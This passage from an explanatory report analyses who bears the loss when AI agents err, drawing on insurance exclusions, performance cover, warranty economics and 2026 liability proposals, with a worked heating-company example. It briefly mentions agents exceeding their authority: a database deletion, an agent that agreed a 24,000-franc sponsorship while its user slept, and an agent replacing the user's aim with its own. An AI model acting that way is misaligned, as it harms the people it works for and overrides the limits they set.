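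Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions on access in October, according to Albu. The liability terms have been less well received. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether lenders were treating customers unfairly.

Blocking an unknown agent is easier to defend than making the customer pay for everything the agent does, because a bank can block agents without deciding who was at fault. A bank would also have a stronger case against customers who share passwords if it offered them a safer alternative. The German bank Scalable Capital lets customers trade through AI assistants, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

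A customer whose bank refuses a refund can turn to the agent's provider, but the provider's terms may also make the customer responsible for the agent's actions. In that case, the customer bears the loss unless a court refuses to enforce one of those terms.

### AI exclusions in liability insurance

A business's general liability policy (public liability in Britain) pays when other people claim for injury or damaged property, but it does not normally cover the business's own financial losses. Professional indemnity insurance covers clients' claims over negligent work, and cyber insurance may pay to restore data.

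Such policies used to cover AI unless something excluded it, which insurers call silent cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes only the advertising claims, and a third applies to policies on products and completed work. Verisk's definition of generative AI includes systems that learn from data and can create content or responses.

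W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, whether or not the system is generative.

Exclusions help insurers avoid a risk that is hard to price. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, so one bad update could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers usually rely on claims being mostly independent, as house fires in different towns are.

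Suppose the injured householder wins £300,000 from the heating company. An ordinary public liability policy would probably pay, up to its limit. If the policy included Verisk's broadest wording, the insurer would refuse on the ground that the injury arose out of the agent's mistake. The company could argue that an agent that only marks reports "urgent" or "routine" creates no content. But either label is arguably a response, and the argument would not help against Berkley's wording. Without cover, the company would have to pay the £300,000 itself and could try to recover up to the £60,000 cap from the provider.

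### Insurance for an agent's performance

Other insurers cover risks that these exclusions remove or that general policies never included. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 under the name aiSure. A provider can use such a policy to back a promise to its customers, and a business can insure the AI it uses. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for losses when an AI tool underperforms. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

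The insurer assesses the system before agreeing to a threshold, because it needs to know how well the system performed at the start. It might decline a system that does badly, or charge more for it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance to a certification standard for agents called AIUC-1. The price therefore depends heavily on the particular agent and its test results, so one customer's premium is a poor guide to another's.

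A hypothetical policy for the heating company pays £10,000 for each miss above an agreed rate, after the company has borne the first £25,000, up to a limit of £250,000. The table applies these terms to the 1,000 untested reports, with 40 misses and a loss of £400,000.

| What the policy covers | Misses above the agreed rate | Insurer pays | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed reports about gas boilers only | None covered | £0 | £400,000 |
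| Calls and oil boilers too, up to 1% missed | 30 | £250,000 | £150,000 |
| Calls and oil boilers too, up to 4% missed | 0 | £0 | £400,000 |

The last row shows why testing can reduce a payout. If the insurer had tested the agent on calls and oil boilers beforehand and measured a 4% miss rate, it would have been unlikely to promise 1%. Performance insurance pays when an agent performs worse than it did in testing, so a poor agent can still be expensive to use, but a quoted threshold of 4% would at least have warned the company.

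A policy's conditions matter as much as its limits. An insurer might require monthly checks, or notice of every model update. In Britain, section 11 of the Insurance Act 2015 prevents an insurer from relying on a breach of some conditions if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. A missed monthly check would probably still defeat the company's claim, because a check might have revealed the misread calls. Section 11 also does not apply to a term that defines the insured risk as a whole, and a clause limiting the policy to typed reports about gas boilers is arguably such a term.

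An insurer that pays can normally take over the company's claim against the provider. The insurer gets no better claim than the company had, so the £60,000 cap would also limit what the insurer could recover.

### Incidents and payments as evidence

Published incidents are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Lemkin and Crane both told their stories on social media, where a deleted database attracts attention. A heating company whose agent misroutes 40 reports may never realize that the errors share a cause, and if it does, it has good reason not to tell its customers. Confidential settlements keep other cases from the public. Nobody publishes how many jobs agents complete without trouble, so the incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

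Who pays for a loss also doesn't reliably show who was legally liable. Replit offered a refund amid wide publicity, and a refund costs a provider far less than the business it could lose by becoming known for deleting databases. A bank might refund a good customer while insisting that it owes nothing. A business that bears its own loss may have had a sound claim that was too small to justify a lawyer's fees.

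Insurers could eventually supply better evidence, because they know both how many agents they cover and how many claims they receive. Their figures would still leave out businesses that could not get insurance and uses that policies exclude. Use outside the tested conditions is one of the uses most likely to be missing.

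## Legal and economic arguments about who should bear the loss

Insurance can spread the heating company's £400,000 loss over many policyholders, but preventing most of it would have been cheaper. Economists who study liability therefore judge a rule partly by the precautions it encourages.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that, apart from doing justice, accident law should keep the total cost of accidents as low as possible. That total includes the harm itself, precautions, insurance and the cost of running the legal system (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). If either of two parties could have prevented an accident alone, Calabresi would put the loss on the one who could have done so at lower cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would arrange this themselves. The heating company and its provider can bargain, but the provider has no dealings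 with the householders whom a missed report might injure.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand set out a test of whether a precaution is worth taking. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. The barge hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat.

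Hand reasoned that a party must take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. He applied this test to the barge's owner, which was itself claiming damages, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. A heating company that left its agent unwatched would be in a similar position. But Hand required an attendant only during daylight working hours, and left open whether one had to be aboard at night. The company might likewise have to review only a sample of the agent's decisions.

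### Two precautions in the heating example

Suppose the provider could block untested reports for £5,000 a year, which would prevent 90% of the £400,000 loss. The company could retest the agent and have staff review its decisions for £30,000, which would prevent 95%. If the two precautions fail independently, the results are:

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
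| None | £0 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Company's retesting and review | £30,000 | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| Provider's block | £5,000 | £40,000 | £45,000 |
| Both | £35,000 | £2,000 | £37,000 |

The provider is the cheapest cost avoider, but relying on the block alone would cost £8,000 more than using both precautions, because the company's measures cost £30,000 and still save £38,000 with the block in place. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that Hand did not specify whether to compare total costs and benefits or those of each additional precaution. They assume he meant those of each additional precaution, and that comparison gives the right answer here.

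The answer changes if the precautions tend to fail on the same reports. Ambiguity might let some reports past the block and also cause staff to misread them. The company's measures are worth adding to the block only if they prevent at least 75% of the remaining £40,000 loss.

### How a liability rule can lose a precaution

If the provider had to compensate the company for every missed report, the company would gain nothing by spending £30,000 on review. The provider would gain nothing by spending £5,000 on a block if the company had to bear every loss, unless customers would pay for it. The table shows what each would do if it considered only its own costs.

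| Rule | Precautions taken | Provider bears | Company bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider bears every loss | Block | £45,000 | £0 | £45,000 |
| Company bears every loss | Review | £0 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Each bears half, whatever its conduct | Block | £25,000 | £20,000 | £45,000 |
| Provider is liable only if it fails to install the block | Both | £5,000 | £32,000 | £37,000 |
| Provider is liable unless the company fails to review | Both | £7,000 | £30,000 | £37,000 |

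No fixed split of the loss would make both precautions worthwhile for the parties paying for them. The company would have to bear at least 79% of the loss for its share of the £38,000 saving to cover the cost of review. Once the company reviews decisions, the block saves only another £18,000, so the provider would have to bear at least 28% to justify spending £5,000 on it. Those shares add up to more than 100%. A split in the same proportions as the *Benavides* verdict, with 67% for the company and 33% for the provider, would make only the block worthwhile.

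The last two rules work because a party can reduce what it owes by taking care. They also require less of a court than fully comparing both parties' conduct. Under the first, the court needs to decide only what a careful provider would have done, because the company bears the remaining loss and so has its own reason to be careful. Under the second, it needs to decide only what a careful company would have done.

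A liability cap does not necessarily weaken these incentives. If a provider without a block faced liability of up to £60,000, it would still have good reason to spend £5,000 on one. It would lose that reason if the contract excluded its liability altogether.

A liability rule that leads to the right precautions may still not lead to the right amount of use. The company decides how many reports of a kind the agent wasn't tested on to give it, and the provider decides how widely to sell the agent. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that no liability rule can correct both decisions, because that would require each party to bear the whole loss.

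### What a warranty is for

The parties could also secure the right precautions through a warranty. Economists have three main theories of what warranties do, and the simplest is that they act as insurance. *Warranties* (Wehrt, 1998) shows that if neither side can affect the failure rate, buyers who dislike risk will prefer full cover and pay a higher price for it. A loss of £400,000 might ruin a heating company, while a large provider could spread it over its customers.

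On the second theory, a warranty signals quality. Suppose one agent misses 1% of urgent calls and another misses 4%, and buyers cannot tell them apart. If both providers promised to pay £10,000 per miss, then over 1,000 urgent calls the better agent's provider would pay £100,000 and the other £400,000. The weaker provider could copy its rival's advertising cheaply, but copying the warranty would be expensive because courts would enforce it.

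Golding points out in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* that this theory assumes every buyer with a defective product makes a claim. A buyer of an AI agent may never notice most of its errors. If customers noticed only one miss in ten, the warranty would cost the two providers £10,000 and £40,000, and the weaker one might be able to afford it.

In 1981 the legal scholar George Priest proposed a third theory, in an article reprinted as *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (2010). He argued that a warranty assigns each loss to whichever party, manufacturer or buyer, can prevent it or insure against it more cheaply. A refrigerator warranty might exclude dislodged shelves, for example, because the owner can put a shelf back for less than it would cost the manufacturer to send someone.

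Priest's theory could also explain why AI providers exclude consequential losses. A misrouted report costs the heating company £10,000, but a misrouted enquiry might cost a furniture shop only £20. If both paid the same price for full cover, the shop would subsidise the heating company. It may be cheaper for each business to buy insurance suited to its own risks.

Priest used 62 product warranties from 1974 to compare his theory with two others. According to one of these, the exploitation theory, manufacturers use their bargaining power to offer as little cover as they can. Priest found that cover did not shrink as manufacturers' market power grew. But Whitford (1982) objected in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* that Priest had not measured who could prevent or insure losses more cheaply, and had overlooked other explanations. Two-thirds of the warranties made buyers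 pay to transport a faulty product to a service centre. This might save money overall or simply discourage claims, and the same is true of a clause that sends small AI disputes to arbitration abroad.

Wehrt adds that some risks cannot be assigned to one side alone. A car engine needs both a competent manufacturer and a careful driver, and an agent that sorts emergencies may need both a capable model and someone to check its work.

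Buyers may also fail to demand a warranty because they underestimate the risk. A heating company that expected the agent to miss 0.2% of untested reports would value full cover for 1,000 of them at about £20,000. A provider that expected it to miss 4% would have to charge about £400,000, so the two would not agree on any cover. In that case, the lack of a warranty does not prove that the company was the better party to bear the loss. Wehrt discusses compulsory warranties, disclosure of failure rates and comparative advertising as remedies, and prefers the last. For AI agents, disclosure has the advantage of not requiring a competitor to have tested the product.

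### Placing most of the loss on the provider

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that developers should generally be strictly liable for harm their agents cause. Customers could in theory reward safer agents by buying them, but they lack the information to choose well, because even the developer cannot fully predict how a complex agent will behave. Liability would give the developer a reason to improve the agent and to explain its limits.

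A provider can also spread the cost of a precaution across its customers. If the £5,000 block is a single piece of software that protects 20 customers, it costs £250 per customer, whereas each customer has to pay for its own reviewers.

Herbosch would make an exception if a deployer knowingly took the risk. The more a deployer understands about an agent's limits, the more care it would owe. For a simple classification tool whose limits the developer had explained thoroughly, the deployer's liability would come close to strict liability. The heating agent is a simple classification tool. If the provider had stated in the instructions that the agent missed 4% of calls, the company should bear the loss, but if the instructions had not mentioned calls, the provider should. A warning that nobody had tested the agent on calls falls in between, because the company would know that there was a risk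 but not how large it was.

American product liability law usually treats an AI system's mistakes as a matter of design, which courts judge by what was reasonable. Herbosch suggests instead classifying inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, for which a manufacturer is liable even if it took reasonable care. A householder could then argue that the heating agent was defective because its training had included too few telephone calls. The company would still need another basis for claiming the money it lost.

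Full compensation could make deployers careless, as the example illustrates when the £30,000 review is not done. Herbosch meets this objection by reducing the developer's liability when the deployer was at fault. The objection that liability would discourage suppliers is harder to meet. One customer's £400,000 loss exceeds six years of fees, so a provider might stop selling to businesses that handle emergencies. Hylton (2013) cites an article by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that found the case for product liability weak for many products, and a reply by John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky that defends product liability. To avoid discouraging suppliers, Herbosch proposes that society bear part of the cost, through compulsory insurance or subsidies, when an AI system also benefits people other than its buyer.

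Some providers could not pay anyway. A start-up with ten customers like the heating company earns £600,000 a year, and two such losses would exceed that. Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that strict liability gives a company too little reason to take care if the damages could exceed its assets.

### Placing most of the loss on the deployer

Priest's theory predates AI agents, but it provides the best argument for leaving most of the loss with the deployer. The heating company chose the reports, knew what a missed emergency would cost and could decide how many staff to put on review. If warranties already assign each risk to whoever can handle it more cheaply, a court that overrides a disclaimer will raise costs for everyone. Herbosch also accepts that a deployer that bears its own losses has a strong reason to consider how far to trust an agent.

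This argument holds only if the deployer knows what it is accepting. The provider may have seen the agent fail on calls elsewhere, while the company has only the 0.2% figure from the provider's test. A small company may also lack the bargaining power to change the terms, even if it understands the risk perfectly. Whitford argues that if Priest's theory explains only some warranty terms, courts might sometimes improve on the contract. For example, a court could enforce a disclaimer that followed full disclosure but not one that concealed a known fault.

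The contract also cannot justify leaving the loss with the householder, who accepted none of its terms. Herbosch argues that people who did not choose to rely on an agent should be able to claim against both the developer and the deployer. The right to claim also affects precautions. With the block in place, the company's measures prevent £38,000 of its own losses, or £66,500 in total if one adds the householder's £300,000 to the original £400,000. A company that never had to compensate householders would consider only the £38,000.

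### Dividing the loss by control

Three papers from 2026 propose dividing responsibility according to what each party controlled. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) discusses agents that operate a person's accounts on other companies' platforms. It proposes certifying agents that meet set standards for security, logging and user authorisation, and barring platforms from refusing a certified agent merely because it is automated. Responsibility for a failure would fall on whoever was best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The provider would be responsible for actions beyond the user's authority, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance, while the user would be responsible for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings.

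Certification would be specific to a task, so approval to compare products would not include approval to buy them. Similarly, a certificate for typed reports about gas boilers would not cover telephone calls. If the company had overridden a warning about this, it would be responsible. If the software had accepted the calls without a warning, neither party's list of responsibilities would clearly apply. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not produce a unique liability rule, but they suggest requiring providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help if a provider could not pay.

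In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use an agent's logs to find where it departed from what the user had authorised. If the agent replaced the user's aim with one of its own, the developer would be strictly liable. If the user controlled each step, ordinary product liability law would apply. If the user set the aim and the agent chose the means, liability would depend on who controlled or approved those means.

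In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the user slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would consider holding the developer, tool provider or deployer liable if the agent had no spending limit or confirmation step. The user might share the blame if they had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

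The heating agent, however, did its assigned task using the reports it was given, but did it badly. Yao's approach would probably treat it as a tool and apply the ordinary rules on defects and warnings. The logs would show when the company began using calls, but not whether the provider should have blocked them. Because the party that keeps the logs may also be the defendant, Yao would let courts treat missing logs as evidence of defective design.

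Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose examining three features of an AI system as evidence of human fault. They treat its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as one for foresight, and its safety features as evidence of the care people took. A diagram of causes would then help a court divide blame among developers, companies that fine-tuned the system, deployers and users. In the heating example, the missing block would count against the provider and the missing review against the company, but a court would still have to decide how much each omission mattered.

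Dividing a loss according to who had control is fairer than using a fixed percentage, but the parties often share control, and a provider can draft terms that assign it to a customer who has little in practice. Disputes over fault are also expensive. In the example, a rule that keeps both precautions in place saves only £8,000 a year compared with making the provider pay for everything, and a single expert report could cost more than that. Schäfer and Schönenberger expect strict liability to produce more claims than negligence, but they expect each claim to cost less.

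According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo argues that courts have no objective way to measure the total cost to society, so they should stop looking for the cheapest cost avoider and adopt strict liability for its certainty. That would still leave open whether the provider or the deployer is strictly liable, and whether the other's carelessness is a defence.

### The missing costs and failure rates

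A court can use the theory to compare precautions, but it must get the figures from elsewhere. Small changes to the invented figures alter the result. For instance, the £5,000 for the block leaves out the cost of sorting the rejected reports by hand. If staff had to sort 900 of them at £10 each, the total cost would be £54,000 with the block alone, against £50,000 with the company's measures alone. The company would then be the cheapest cost avoider, although using both precautions would still cost the least, at £46,000.

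The failure rate matters even more. For 1,000 untested reports, the block is worth £5,000 if the agent would miss more than about 0.06% of them. Adding the company's measures is worthwhile only if the agent would miss more than about 3.2%. Effects in controlled tests have varied so much between models that a published figure could not show whether a particular agent would exceed that 3.2% threshold.

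A court also has to use the rate that a careful company would have expected at the time, not the one it discovered later. At the tested rate of 0.2%, the expected loss was only £20,000, so spending £30,000 to prevent it would not have been worthwhile, even without a block. At 4%, it clearly would have been. Whether the company was careless therefore depends on how far it should have trusted the provider's test, and on whether a short, cheap trial with its own call transcripts would have revealed the higher rate.
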